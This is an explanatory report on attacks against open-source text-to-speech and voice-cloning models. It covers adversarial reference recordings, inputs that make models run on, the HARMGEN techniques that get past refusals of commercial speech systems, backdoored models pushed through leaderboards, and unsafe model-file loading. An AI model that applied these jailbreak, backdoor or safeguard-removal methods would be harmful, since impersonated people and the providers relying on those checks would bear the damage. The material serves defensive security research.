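# Security of open-source text-to-speech models: how they fare under attack and which access restrictions are recommended

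## What is an open text-to-speech model, and what does attacking one mean?

Text-to-speech (TTS) software turns written text into spoken audio. Screen readers, navigation systems, audiobooks and voice assistants use it. Current systems are neural networks trained on thousands to millions of hours of recorded speech, and many can speak in the voice of a person who is not in those recordings. The numbers a network learns in training are called its parameters, or weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whether or not the developer also publishes the training code and data.

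Attackers can target an open text-to-speech model itself, use its output to impersonate people, or defeat safeguards such as detectors and watermarks. All three depend on how the model works and which parts its developer has published.

### From a sentence to a sound

Most text-to-speech systems first normalise the text, so that "My train leaves at 5:40" becomes "My train leaves at five forty", and then split it into units. Some convert the words into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. Others use subwords, which are fragments of ordinary spelling. Arata and Kurihara (2026), in *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report*, chose subwords because subwords don't require a separate pronunciation converter for every language.

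The main network then predicts the sound in a compressed form. Older designs such as Tacotron predict a spectrogram, a grid that records how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment. A component called a vocoder then turns the spectrogram into a waveform. Many newer designs instead use a neural audio codec, a trained compressor that encodes speech into codes and decodes them back into sound. Predicting speech then resembles predicting text, with codes in place of words.

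*Voxtral TTS* (2026) describes a model of this kind from the French company Mistral. Its codec divides sound into 12.5 frames per second and represents each frame by 37 codes. One is a "semantic" code, which mainly carries what the speaker is saying, and the other 36 are "acoustic" codes, which carry how it sounds. If the sentence about the train lasts two seconds, the model must produce 25 frames, or 925 codes. A transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, receives an encoded reference recording followed by the text, and predicts one semantic code per frame until it emits an end marker. For each frame, a smaller network turns random noise into the 36 acoustic codes in eight steps. The codec's decoder then expands the 925 codes into 48,000 audio samples.

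The voice comes from the reference encoder, which turns a recording of a person into numbers the model can use to imitate them. In Voxtral TTS, the codec's own encoder does this with a clip of 3 to 30 seconds. Other systems reduce the clip to a speaker embedding, a single list of numbers that represents how a voice sounds. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) explains in *Custom Voices With Qwen3-TTS* that the embedding in this open model family is a list of 2,048 numbers that are similar for the same voice and different for different voices. A weighted average of two such lists produced a voice between those of the two speakers.

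Embeddings also pick up traces of the microphone and the room. Ronacher cut a podcast into two-second windows and tried to identify the host by comparing embeddings. The Qwen3-TTS encoder failed when the reference was a conference talk, but classified 98% of the remaining windows correctly when the reference was 20 seconds from the same episode. An encoder built for speaker verification, which automatically checks whether a speaker is who they claim to be, reached 97% using the conference talk. This was an informal test on one podcast, but it is a reason to be cautious about any claim that a clone is "similar" to its original.

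Zero-shot voice cloning copies a voice from a short clip with no further training. Alternatively, a user can fine-tune the model by continuing its training on recordings of one speaker, so that the voice becomes part of the model's parameters. Fine-tuning requires more recordings, more computing power and some skill. The recordings must also be in the form that the model predicts, such as spectrograms or codes. Any audio software can compute a spectrogram, but only the codec's encoder can produce codes, so a missing encoder can hinder both methods.

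### What "open" can include

Developers use the word "open" for quite different bundles of files. The parts differ in what they allow a person to do.

| Part | What it gives to someone who downloads it |
|---|---|
| Weights and inference code (the program that runs the model) | Speech generation without the developer's servers; gradients; the freedom to edit or delete any safeguard in the program |
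| Reference encoder | Zero-shot cloning of new voices; gradients that run from a recording to its representation in the model |
| Training code | An easier route to fine-tuning on a chosen speaker, or to changing the model's behaviour |
| Training data | The means to train a similar model from scratch; knowledge of which sources feed it |
| Licence | Legal permission for certain uses, with no technical effect |

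A gradient shows, for each number in an input, how the model's output would change if that number changed slightly. An attacker with gradients can adjust a recording step by step in the direction that produces the desired mistake. The result is an adversarial example, an input altered slightly and deliberately so that a model gives a wrong output. Computing gradients exactly requires the model's parameters, or weights, which are available to everyone once they are published.

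Security researchers distinguish white-box attacks, made with access to the target's parameters, from black-box attacks, made without it. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025), which covers 86 studies, divides the second group further. In its scheme, a "grey-box" attacker sees the target's confidence scores, while a strict black-box attacker sees only whether the target accepted or rejected the audio. Open models matter even when the target is proprietary, because an attacker can prepare an adversarial example on an open model and then try it on the target. According to the survey, this transfer between models is the main reason that black-box attacks succeed in practice.

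Releases vary widely in what they include and what uses they allow. Mistral's licence for the Voxtral TTS weights excludes commercial use. According to the *ZONOS2 Technical Report* (2026) by Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, the American company Zyphra published ZONOS2 in June 2026 with weights and example inference code. In November it added training code for the model's successor. Arata and Kurihara published code and weights, and built their training set from two existing speech collections, Emilia and LibriHeavy. Some developers publish a model but withhold its reference encoder, which leaves users with a fixed set of voices.

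### Three kinds of failure

**Attacks on the model** make it malfunction or change what it does. An attacker can use a crafted input, such as a doctored reference recording sent to a company that runs an open model as a service. This harms the company and its customers, and it is easiest to prepare with the model's weights, which are public when the model is open. An attacker can also alter the weights and offer the changed copy for download, which harms the people who install it.

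An attacker can poison a model's training data without access to the finished model, as long as they can get recordings into the training set. Kamel and colleagues describe two forms of this attack on systems that recognise voices. In "dirty-label" poisoning, the attacker labels speaker A's recording as speaker B's, a mismatch that an audit can find. In "clean-label" poisoning, the attacker subtly alters the audio but keeps the correct label, so the file passes inspection. Their examples don't cover speech generators, but developers of those models also collect more audio than anyone can check by ear.

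People may also tamper with the input for a good reason. For example, someone can use the same technique as an attacker to add a protective perturbation to their own recordings, a small change that makes models copy the voice badly.

**Impersonation.** The model works as its developer intended, and the harm comes from what the user does with the speech. A fraudster needs a cloning model and a recording of the person being imitated, but no access to the system or person that the fake voice will deceive. The recording does not have to be good. Ronacher used 28 seconds of a conference talk and remarked that a clone of that quality, heard over a poor phone line, could easily fool a grandparent. Impersonation harms both the people whose voices are copied and the people or institutions that believe the copy.

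Kamel and colleagues list three large frauds. In 2019 criminals cloned the voice of a German chief executive and persuaded an energy executive in Britain to transfer €220,000. In 2020 others used a synthetic voice and forged emails to take about $35 million from a bank in the United Arab Emirates. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup paid out $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of several executives. The survey presents these cases as evidence that voice authentication is vulnerable, which is somewhat of a stretch, because it describes people being deceived and mentions no automatic voice checks. It also doesn't identify the software used, so the cases show that cloned voices can do harm but not how much of that harm comes from open models.

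**Defeat of safeguards.** A bank may run a voice check together with a deepfake detector, a classifier that judges whether speech is real or synthetic. A developer may mark generated speech with a watermark, an inaudible signal that software can later use to recognise the speech's origin. The attacker is usually an impersonator who also alters the synthetic speech until the detector accepts it as real, or removes the watermark. Anyone who relied on the safeguard bears the loss, including people who would have been more careful without it.

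The access needed depends on the safeguard. With the parameters of both the voice check and the detector, an attacker can search for audio that fools the two at once. Kamel and colleagues write the quantity to minimise as

L = L_auth + λ · L_spoof

where L_auth is large when the voice check rejects the audio, L_spoof is large when the detector recognises it as fake, and λ sets how much weight the second goal gets. Without the parameters, the attacker has to work from the scores that the system returns or hope for transfer from another model. Kamel and colleagues also found that adversarial changes often stop working once a loudspeaker plays the audio and a microphone records it again. Plain cloned speech, by their account, regularly fools both machines and listeners without any access to the target's parameters. A watermark that the inference code adds to the output is an easier obstacle,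 since the user of an open model can delete the lines that add it.

### How researchers measure success

A voice check compares embeddings. At enrolment it stores an embedding of the customer's voice, and at each later attempt it computes a new one and measures how closely the two point in the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of the two lists' geometric lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but these examples use two. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, −3), the top is 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0. Similarity ranges from −1 to 1, though many speech papers multiply it by 100. Scores from different encoders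 are not comparable because each encoder places voices differently.

The check accepts a voice if the similarity exceeds a threshold. The false-accept rate is the share of attempts that the system should reject but accepts. Suppose the threshold is 0.60 and 1,000 strangers try to pass as a customer. If 30 succeed, the false-accept rate is 3%. If the same system is then tested with 1,000 clones of the customer's voice and accepts 700, its false-accept rate against clones is 70%. These figures are invented for illustration, but a false-accept rate in a real product claim also means little unless the reader knows whether it was measured against strangers, clones or something else.

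Raising the threshold keeps more impostors out and also turns away more genuine customers. The invented figures below show the trade.

| Threshold | Strangers accepted | Genuine customers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8% | 1% |
| 0.60 | 3% | 3% |
| 0.70 | 1% | 9% |

The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two kinds of error are equally common, here 3%. A lower EER is better, and 50% is no better than guessing. Researchers also use the EER for deepfake detectors, where a false acceptance is a synthetic recording that passes as real.

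An equal error rate (EER) does not reflect how rare fakes are. If a call centre receives 100,000 calls, of which 100 are synthetic, a detector that misclassifies 3% of synthetic calls and 3% of genuine ones will catch 97 fakes but also flag 2,997 genuine calls.

### ZONOS3-Mini, an open model of late 2026

Zyphra released ZONOS3-Mini in November 2026. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a main network of 886 million parameters, of which about 100 million are active at each step. The separate codec has 1.99 billion parameters, but Zyphra also supplies a reduced decoder of 144 million for small devices. The model can clone a voice from either a coded reference clip or an embedding of 192 numbers. Compressed versions take up between 0.66 and 1.03 gigabytes.

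It runs inside a web browser, fast enough for a conversation. Clark and colleagues measured less than 800 milliseconds before the first sound on a Google Pixel 9 phone and less than 450 on a MacBook Air, with speech then arriving in real time. Antipov (2026), in *Клонирование голоса перебралось в телефон*, a report on the Russian news site SecurityLab, gives Zyphra's figures as 570 and 150 milliseconds.

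Other open models run on similar hardware. Kyutai's *Text-to-speech* page offers Pocket TTS, a 100-million-parameter model from January 2026 that runs in real time on an ordinary processor. Users who run it locally can clone a voice from any audio sample. In *Edge AI in wonderland*, Gian Marco Iodice (2026) describes using a version of Qwen3-TTS on an Android phone to open a talk in Shenzhen in Mandarin, in Iodice's own voice.

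Clark and colleagues tested the quality of the clones on 55 sets of recordings, 35 of clean read speech and 20 of everyday speech of uneven recording quality ("in the wild"). They used an encoder called ReDimNet to score how close each clone was to its reference clip, and how close another genuine recording of the same person was to that clip.

| Cosine similarity to the reference clip, × 100 | Clean | In the wild |
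|---|---|---|
| ZONOS3-Mini, cloning from an embedding | 83.4 | 77.3 |
| ZONOS3-Mini, cloning from a coded clip | 76.5 | 58.1 |
| Another real recording of the same person | 70.7 | 79.3 |

On everyday recordings, the better clones score within two points of the real speaker. On clean speech they score well above the real speaker, probably because a clone imitates one clip, including its recording conditions, while a person sounds a little different each time. Consistent with this, output from an earlier stage of the model scored 58.0 against the reference clip and 52.2 against a different recording of the same speaker.

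The scores also slightly overstate the model's ability, because Zyphra used ReDimNet in the last stage of training to reward similar-sounding output. That stage raised the in-the-wild score from 74.0 to 77.3, so the model already had most of its ability before then. The scores don't measure how such clones fare against a real voice check, which has its own encoder and threshold.

Closed services no longer have a clear lead in copying voices. On everyday recordings in four languages, ZONOS3-Mini scored 77.5 for similarity, against 76.4 for Cartesia's Sonic 3.6 and 61.4 for Inworld's TTS 2. Clark and colleagues give no similarity score for ElevenLabs v4 on these recordings. The closed services were easier to understand. A speech recogniser got 5.0% of the words wrong in ZONOS3-Mini's output, compared with 3.3% in Cartesia's and 3.0% in ElevenLabs v4's. This difference of about two words in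 a hundred would hardly hinder an impostor on a bad phone line.

The model was also cheap to train. Antipov reports that it took 112 Nvidia H100 processors about two and a half days, or some 6,700 processor-hours. Many companies and some university laboratories could afford that, but they would also need the speech data. Zyphra's corpus holds 6.1 million hours of speech from public and private collections.

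The technical report does not mention a watermark, a consent check or any other safeguard against misuse. Zyphra's *ZONOS3-Mini* model page lists 43 languages and the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, including commercially. The sample code on the page specifies a reference clip of 5 to 10 seconds.

Google's Gemini 3.8 TTS, a closed service, also clones voices, but it first requires 30 seconds of audio and a consent check, according to Constantin (2026) in *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them*. Google can enforce the check because it controls the service that makes the clone. Antipov points out that speech generated on the user's own device doesn't have to pass through the developer's servers, which makes misuse harder to control. Zyphra could have built a consent check into the browser version, but anyone with the published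 code could remove it.

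## Can the model itself be manipulated or tampered with?

A cloning model's output depends on the text, the reference recording and the weights. Researchers have changed each of these to make open models speak in the wrong voice, talk several times longer than they should or switch to a strange tone at a particular word. Several programs that load the weights also have flaws that let an attacker take control of the user's computer.

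### Altered reference recordings

When a model clones a voice from a speaker embedding, an attacker can look for a small change to a recording of speaker A that moves its embedding towards speaker B's. If the change is small enough, people still hear speaker A in the recording, but the model generates speech that resembles speaker B.

An attacker who has the encoder's weights can use its gradients to find such a change. A common method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats this step:

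δ ← δ − α · sign(∇L), with every sample of δ between −ε and ε

Here δ is the change to the recording, α is the step size, and L is a number that falls as the embedding gets closer to speaker B's. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient, so each sample moves up or down by the same amount. The limit ε keeps the total change small.

Small changes are enough because a recording has so many samples. Two seconds of audio at 16,000 samples per second contain 32,000. Suppose one number in the embedding were a weighted sum of these samples, with each weight either 0.001 or −0.001. Raising every sample with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowering every other sample by the same amount would increase the sum by 32,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.32. Random noise of the same size would typically shift it by only about 0.002, because most of the changes would cancel. Real encoders are more complicated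 than a sum, but small changes add up in a similar way.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defenses...* on two cloning systems they had trained themselves. One used VITS, a compact speech model, and learned from English audiobooks. The other used a language model that predicts audio codes, and learned from about 1,000 hours of Mandarin. The attackers had full access to the encoders and could change each sample by up to 5% of the recording's peak. They made 2,560 altered recordings with PGD and another 2,560 with Adam, an algorithm that also uses gradients from earlier steps.

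The attack succeeded for 99.2% to 100% of the recordings, depending on the system and the method. However, Li and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the *embedding* of the altered recording was closest to the target speaker's. The speech they generated from the altered recordings was much less similar to the target. The table gives the cosine similarities for PGD, the stronger method.

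| What they compared | VITS system | Language-model system |
|---|---|---|
| Altered recording and target speaker | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Speech generated from the altered recording, and target speaker | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Speech generated from the altered recording, and original speaker | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Speech generated from an unaltered recording, and its own speaker | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Speech generated from an unaltered recording, and target speaker | 0.00 | 0.19 |

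In the VITS system, the attack produced a clone with a similarity of 0.31 to the target speaker, nearly as high as the 0.37 the system scored against the right speaker when given an unaltered recording. Both scores are low because this system clones voices poorly in general. In the language-model system, the attack scored 0.38, about halfway between the 0.19 of an unrelated voice and the 0.57 of an ordinary clone. In both systems, almost nothing of the original speaker's voice remained.

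Li and colleagues call the changes imperceptible but report no listening test. They say they chose a fairly large limit to save computing time, and that more steps would allow smaller changes.

*TTS-Guard* (Yue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence, although its aim is to let the owner of a speech model prove that somebody else's service runs a stolen copy. The owner prepares a recording of speaker A that makes this one model produce the voice of speaker B, and submits it to the suspect service. If the service repeatedly returns speaker B's voice, it is probably running the owner's model.

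The method worked on five openly available systems: YourTTS, XTTS, TorToiSe, OpenVoice and CosyVoice 2. Yue and colleagues measured how often the generated speech was closer to speaker B than to speaker A. This happened in 96.4% of attempts when they chose pairs of speakers with similar voices. For random pairs the average was 37.4%, ranging from 26% for TorToiSe to 54% for XTTS. An impersonator would therefore do best with a source voice that resembles the victim's. Even then, the speech might not pass as B, because the test only measured whether it was closer to B than to A.

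The altered recordings often kept working after Yue and colleagues modified the model. The success rate was 93% after light fine-tuning, 86% after compressing the weights to four bits each, and 62% against a smaller model trained to copy the original. Yue and colleagues had prepared these recordings on modified copies as well as on the original. Recordings prepared only on the original averaged 31% against modified models. A company that fine-tunes an open model for its own product is therefore not safe from attacks developed on the public version.

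On unrelated models, the recordings produced the wrong voice in only 5.8% of attempts. The rate is low partly by design, because recordings that also work on other people's models can't prove ownership. When Yue and colleagues stopped optimising against unrelated models, the rate rose to 18.7%.

### Who is at risk from altered recordings?

An impersonator who runs an open model at home has no use for this attack. Preparing it requires a recording of the target, and giving that recording directly to the model produces a better clone.

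The attack is more useful when someone else runs the model and checks the reference recordings. Suppose a service checks consent by accepting a recording only if it matches the customer's live voice. An attacker could submit an altered recording of their own voice, pass the check and receive speech that resembles the victim's. Altered recordings rarely work on other models, which would help the attacker here because a separate encoder in the consent check would still identify the attacker's own voice. The service could prevent this by also comparing the generated speech with the customer's voice. Neither Li and colleagues nor Yue and colleagues tested a service with a consent check, so the threat is plausible but unproven. Withholding the encoder's weights would prevent attackers from computing exact gradients, though they could still prepare recordings on a similar model.

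Someone with access to a company's reference recordings could also sabotage them to make its narrator or voice assistant sound like somebody else. People can alter their own recordings in the same way, and *E2E-VGuard* (2025) describes a tool that misleads speaker encoders to protect the speaker.

### Two defences and their costs

Li and colleagues tested two ways to make a cloning system resist altered recordings.

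**Adversarial training** teaches the encoder to ignore the changes. The developer makes altered recordings, labels each with its actual speaker, and continues training the encoder on both altered and normal recordings. The developer must then retrain the speech model on the new embeddings, so repairing a finished system this way takes a lot of work. Li and colleagues tried it only on the VITS system.

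**Purification** cleans the recording before it reaches the encoder. Li and colleagues used a diffusion model, a network that learns to recover clean speech from noisy speech. It works in two stages. First, the program mixes random noise into the recording:

x_t = √a · x_0 + √(1 − a) · noise

where x_0 is the recording, x_t is the noisy version, and a falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of noise steps t grows. The noise drowns out the attacker's carefully arranged changes. The network then removes the noise step by step. Because it has learned what normal speech is like, it tends to restore the speech without the attacker's changes.

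The next table shows the results for the VITS system. Where a cell has two figures, the first is the result against Adam and the second is the result against PGD. The last column gives the encoder's equal error rate (EER) on ordinary recordings.

| Defence | Attack succeeded | Encoder matched the right speaker | EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.53% / 100% | 0.47% / 0% | 0.96% |
| Adversarial training with Adam examples | 9.65% / 37.85% | 90.35% / 62.15% | 2.35% |
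| Adversarial training with PGD examples | 1.56% / 4.02% | 98.44% / 95.98% | 4.63% |
| Purification | 0.39% / 2.34% | 91.41% / 83.98% | 0.96% |

Adversarial training with PGD examples protected the encoder well but made it almost five times as likely to confuse speakers in normal use. Training with the weaker Adam examples reduced accuracy less, but more than a third of PGD attacks still succeeded. A developer who trains against one attack can't assume the encoder will resist a stronger one.

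Purification left the encoder unchanged and stopped nearly all attacks, but it did not always restore the original voice. For about 14% of the recordings that Li and colleagues had altered with PGD, the cleaned version matched neither the target nor the original speaker but a third person. Adding more noise steps lowered the attack's success rate further, but beyond a certain point it also erased the speaker's characteristics. On the language-model system, purification cut the attack's success rate to less than 1% and recovered the right speaker in 89% to 92% of cases.

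Adversarial training with PGD examples preserved the original speaker's voice in the generated speech better than purification did, although it left the encoder with a higher EER. Speech generated from altered recordings scored 0.33 to 0.36 for similarity to the original speaker after adversarial training, almost the 0.37 achieved with unaltered recordings, but only 0.15 to 0.18 after purification. Adversarial training may therefore suit a cloning service better, since purification yields a poor clone, although it does prevent the system from producing the wrong voice.

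Purification also damages unaltered recordings, so Li and colleagues added a classifier that sends only suspicious recordings to purification. The classifier recognised every altered recording of the types in its training data. The researchers left unfamiliar attacks to future work.

Yue and colleagues got a much less favourable result with De-AntiFake, a purifier designed for voice cloning. Their altered recordings still worked in 83% of attempts after purification. In the frequency band that mattered most, De-AntiFake removed only 14% of the change's energy. The two results are not directly comparable, because Yue and colleagues used speaker pairs that were already similar, which made the attack easier. The results still show that purification can't be relied on against every attack.

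When a model is open, an attacker can also download the hardened encoder or the purifier and design a new attack against the defended model. Li and colleagues do not report an attack tailored to their purifier, so their figures are best read as measuring protection against attackers who don't know about the defence.

### Inputs that make the model run on

To determine when to stop, some speech models predict at each step whether the speech is complete, while others predict the duration of each piece of text in advance. An attacker can interfere with either mechanism to make the model generate far more audio than the text requires.

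In *TTSlow*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) attacked one open model that predicts a stopping point, SpeechT5, and one that predicts durations, VITS. One version of the attack changed about 5% of the characters in the text, sometimes to characters that look the same on screen, and the other altered the speaker embedding. They used the models' gradients to find the changes and tested 100 sentences from each of three collections.

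The average success rate was 90.39%, but Gao and colleagues counted any output at least 20% longer than normal as a success. That is a low bar for SpeechT5. Character changes that they had not optimised at all met it for 39% to 80% of sentences, depending on the collection. The average increase in length says more about the damage:

| Attack | SpeechT5 | VITS |
|---|---|---|
| Altered text | 53% to 79% longer | 31% to 58% longer |
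| Altered speaker embedding | 180% to 313% longer | 41% to 185% longer |

In the worst case, 313%, the output was about four times its normal length. The change was also easy to notice because the extra audio contained repeated phrases, wrong words, noise and long silences. For one sample sentence, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the normal speech 9 out of 10 for clarity and the speech from altered embeddings 2 and 5.

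Altering the embedding did the most harm, but an attacker can do this only where a service accepts embeddings from users. Some current models, including ZONOS3-Mini, allow this. Altered text is a more realistic threat because every speech service accepts text.

This attack poses little risk to people who run a model on their own computer. A company that runs an open model for others pays for the extra computing time, and enough such requests could slow the service for everyone. Gao and colleagues also warn of delays to bank notifications, fire alarms and car navigation. That seems far-fetched, since an attacker would first have to control the text or the voice of those messages.

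A service can limit the damage by capping the length of the output. An English sentence of 100 characters takes roughly seven seconds to say, so the service could stop generating audio after fifteen. An attacker might still double the computation a request uses, but could not increase it indefinitely.

Recent models have the same weakness. *Never Stop Speaking* (Cheng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on open speech-dialogue models, which take a spoken question and reply in speech. With access to the weights, the researchers slightly altered recordings of questions and counted a success only when the reply reached the cap they had set, 1,024 units of output. They succeeded with 87% of recordings on LFM2.5-Audio and 84% on Fun-Audio-Chat. The average reply grew from about 200 units to more than 900, much of it meaningless silence. Random noise did not have this effect. These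 are not pure text-to-speech models, but they generate speech in a similar way, one unit after another until an end marker. The cap limited the length of the replies in these tests, and the attack would have cost a provider more if the cap had been higher.

### Speech with harmful content

A text-to-speech model can also cause harm through what it is made to say, regardless of whose voice it uses. Chen, Wang and colleagues (*Synthetic Voices, Real Threats*, 2025) prompted speech systems to read out hateful and abusive sentences. They used 413 English sentences from online comments, 881 Chinese sentences from social media and 62 they compiled themselves, and tried each one ten times.

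The open model IndexTTS and Google's conventional text-to-speech service had no mechanism for refusing and read out everything. Commercial systems built on large language models did refuse, but at varying rates. With the English comments, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-audio refused 87% of attempts, its GPT-4o-mini-tts 43%, and Alibaba's Qwen-omni-turbo 10%. Refusals were less common in Chinese, at 36%, 0% and 2% respectively.

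Chen and colleagues then developed HARMGEN, a set of five techniques for getting past the refusals. Some disguise the meaning of the text, and others supply the offensive words as audio. All five greatly reduced refusals in tests on five commercial systems. For example, disguising the meaning alone made GPT-4o-mini-tts and Google's Gemini-2.5-live each produce every one of the researchers' own sentences that the system had refused in all ten earlier attempts.

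A provider can still check the output before the user receives it. Many of these systems generate text alongside the audio, and Chen and colleagues ran that text through OpenAI's moderation tool. It caught between 57% and 93% of the harmful outputs, depending on the technique. Reaching 93% required undoing the disguise before checking, and without that step the tool caught 72% of the same outputs. All these results come from one commercial model and 62 sentences the researchers compiled, so they are only a rough guide to how well moderation would work elsewhere.

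When someone runs an open model on their own computer, no provider can refuse the request, examine the output or close the user's account. The developer could train the model to refuse, but Chen and colleagues point out that users can remove such behaviour by fine-tuning. The first opportunity to intervene comes when the user uploads the audio to a platform. Chen and colleagues transcribed the finished audio and checked the transcript, which caught at least 66% of their examples. The rate fell sharply when they made small changes to the audio to confuse the transcription.

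Chen and colleagues left open models out of their main tests, partly because commercial services require less computing power and would therefore attract more abusers. That argument is weaker now that a model such as ZONOS3-Mini runs in a web browser. Still, hateful speech has never required special software. Chen and colleagues argue that a speech model adds anonymity, because speakers can publish a recording without revealing their own voice.

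A company that offers an open model as an online service can block harmful speech more easily than a developer who publishes the weights, because it can check the text before generating audio. An ordinary text-to-speech model says only what is in the text, so the company can see what the model will say. It would have to check a user's requests together, because a harmful message can be spread across several that seem harmless.

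### Models with hidden behaviour

People who download an open model usually trust whoever uploaded it. An attacker can exploit that trust by publishing a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The model otherwise works normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models*, built a backdoor into StyleTTS 2, a well-regarded open speech model. They fine-tuned it on speech that was slow and sleepy when a sentence contained the word "Amazon" and normal otherwise. They then generated 200 sentences in ten voices, each with five different brand names (Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Spotify), and counted a success when the Amazon version took the longest to say. This happened in 16.9% of cases with the unmodified model, close to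 the 20% expected by chance, and in 98.7% with the modified one.

For the attack to work, people would also have to choose the modified model. Many developers consult public rankings, called leaderboards, when they select a model. The original StyleTTS 2 was 15th on TTSDS v2, a leaderboard that scores speech models automatically. Suri and colleagues did not submit the backdoored version, but they calculated that it would come 20th, which is still respectable.

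Other leaderboards rank models by the votes of listeners, who choose between two anonymous samples. A developer who could recognise their own model could cheat by voting for it. In a simulation with 13 models, the slow delivery of the word "Amazon" identified the backdoored model without error.

A sleepy voice is fairly harmless, though a company might object to having its name spoken that way. Suri and colleagues chose it to show that a speech model can carry a backdoor. Their experiment doesn't show whether a backdoor could reliably do something more damaging, such as changing an account number in a spoken message.

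A backdoor could also be triggered by a person's voice instead of a word. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned speech-recognition models so that one person's natural voice set off the hidden behaviour. The backdoor worked on 90.2% of attempts with Whisper-medium and 97.0% with Parakeet, and other people's voices rarely or never triggered it. Creating it took as little as two minutes of the person's speech. These models turn speech into text, so the result may not apply to voice-cloning models. But cloning models also take a voice as input, and a tester who varies only the words would miss this kind of backdoor.

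Modified copies are common on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Suri and colleagues found 3,029 text-to-speech models there in May 2025, with about 6.1 million downloads in a month. Fine-tuned or compressed copies accounted for about 350,000 of these downloads, or just under 6%, compared with about 38% for text-generation models. Users of speech models were therefore more likely than users of text-generation models to download an original, which reduces the risk from tampered copies but doesn't remove it.

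Suri and colleagues recommend that leaderboard operators keep most test data secret, require voters to log in and look for suspicious voting patterns. These measures would make it harder to push a bad model up the rankings, but they don't detect backdoors. TTSDS v2 already keeps its reference recordings secret, and the backdoored StyleTTS 2 would still have ranked 20th. Users are safer if they download a model from its original developer and check that the files match those the developer published.

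### Unsafe files and flawed programs

An attacker can hide a program in the model file instead of training a backdoor. Most open speech models use PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks. Its traditional file format relies on pickle, a Python system for storing data. A pickle file can contain instructions that Python runs when it opens the file. Loading a tampered model in this format may give the attacker control of the computer, including any private recordings on it.

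*Unsafe Deserialization in AI/ML Frameworks via torch.load() / yaml.load()* (Ning, 2026) explains a PyTorch setting that restricts loading to a model's weights. The setting has been on by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025, but programs that use older versions or turn it off are still vulnerable. Ning found this vulnerability in version 0.22.0 of Coqui TTS, a widely used collection of speech models, and rated it 7.8 on the standard severity scale from 0 to 10.

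GPT-SoVITS, a popular program for cloning and converting voices through a web page, has five flaws of this type. GitHub Security Lab found that the program lets users specify the location of a model file and opens the file without this protection. The team asked the project for a security contact in March 2025 and again in May. In June, after its usual 90-day waiting period, it requested public catalogue numbers for the flaws.

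The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published the five flaws in July. NVD's *CVE-2025-49837* (2025) covers all versions up to 20250228v3 and lists no corrected version known at the time. OSV's *CVE-2025-49841*, an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, gives another of the five a severity of 8.9. That rating assumes that the attacker can reach the program over a network and needs no account or help from the user. People who keep the web page on their own computer and load only trusted files are much less exposed than those who put it on the internet.

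CosyVoice, another widely used family of cloning models, has similar problems. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-31251* (2026), the CosyVoice server program runs an attacker's code if the operator starts it with a tampered model folder. Debian's *CVE-2026-31252* reports the same weakness in the web interface, and Debian's *CVE-2026-31232* describes a related flaw in how the program loads a model folder.

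Files of speaker embeddings can also be dangerous. According to *CVE-2026-31249* (2026), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, a CosyVoice tool for preparing training data opens these files in the same unsafe way. A file in this format can contain a program even when it appears to contain only a voice, and people might share such files casually.

RVC, a program that converts one person's speech into another person's voice, has a different weakness. It inserts text from the user into commands that it runs on the server. GitHub Security Lab reported eleven flaws in RVC, and a contributor replied that the project was "not fully active". OSV's *CVE-2025-43844* (2025) rates the severity of one flaw at 8.9 out of 10 and lists no known fix at the time of publication.

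Applio, a similar voice-conversion tool, had an unsafe-loading flaw with an even higher severity score of 9.8. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-27781* (2025) notes that a fix is available. How long users stay exposed therefore depends less on how severe a flaw is than on whether someone still maintains the program, since anyone can keep downloading an open project after its developers have stopped working on it.

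It is unclear how often criminals use these flaws. The security company OffSeq's listing for one of the CosyVoice flaws, *CVE-2026-31250* (2026), shows no published attack program and no reported attacks as of 6 December 2026. OffSeq cautions that this lack of evidence does not prove safety.

These flaws are in the software around the models, and developers can fix them without withholding anything. They can turn on PyTorch's restriction, or distribute weights in a format such as safetensors, which stores only numbers and basic descriptions of them. Neither measure stops a backdoor like the one in StyleTTS 2, because that backdoor is in the numbers themselves.

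## How often does a cloned voice pass a voice identity check?

In laboratory tests, a voice check that accepts only one stranger in 10,000 can accept half or more of good clones. Reporters have also used cloned voices to pass the checks on their own bank accounts. In the large frauds on record, however, the criminals deceived people instead of software.

### How a voice check decides

A voice check uses an encoder to convert a caller's speech into an embedding, and accepts the caller if that embedding is close enough to the one stored when the customer enrolled. The encoder learns from recordings of many people to produce similar embeddings for the same person and dissimilar ones for different people. Some systems average the embeddings of several enrolment recordings to reduce the influence of any one noisy clip. *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (2026) describes this method.

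Developers usually choose the threshold by comparing recordings of different people. For a false-accept rate of 0.01%, they pick the score that only one such comparison in 10,000 exceeds. This rate measures how often two people happen to sound alike. A cloning model is built to copy the customer's voice, so a clone's scores fall much closer to the customer's own than another person's do.

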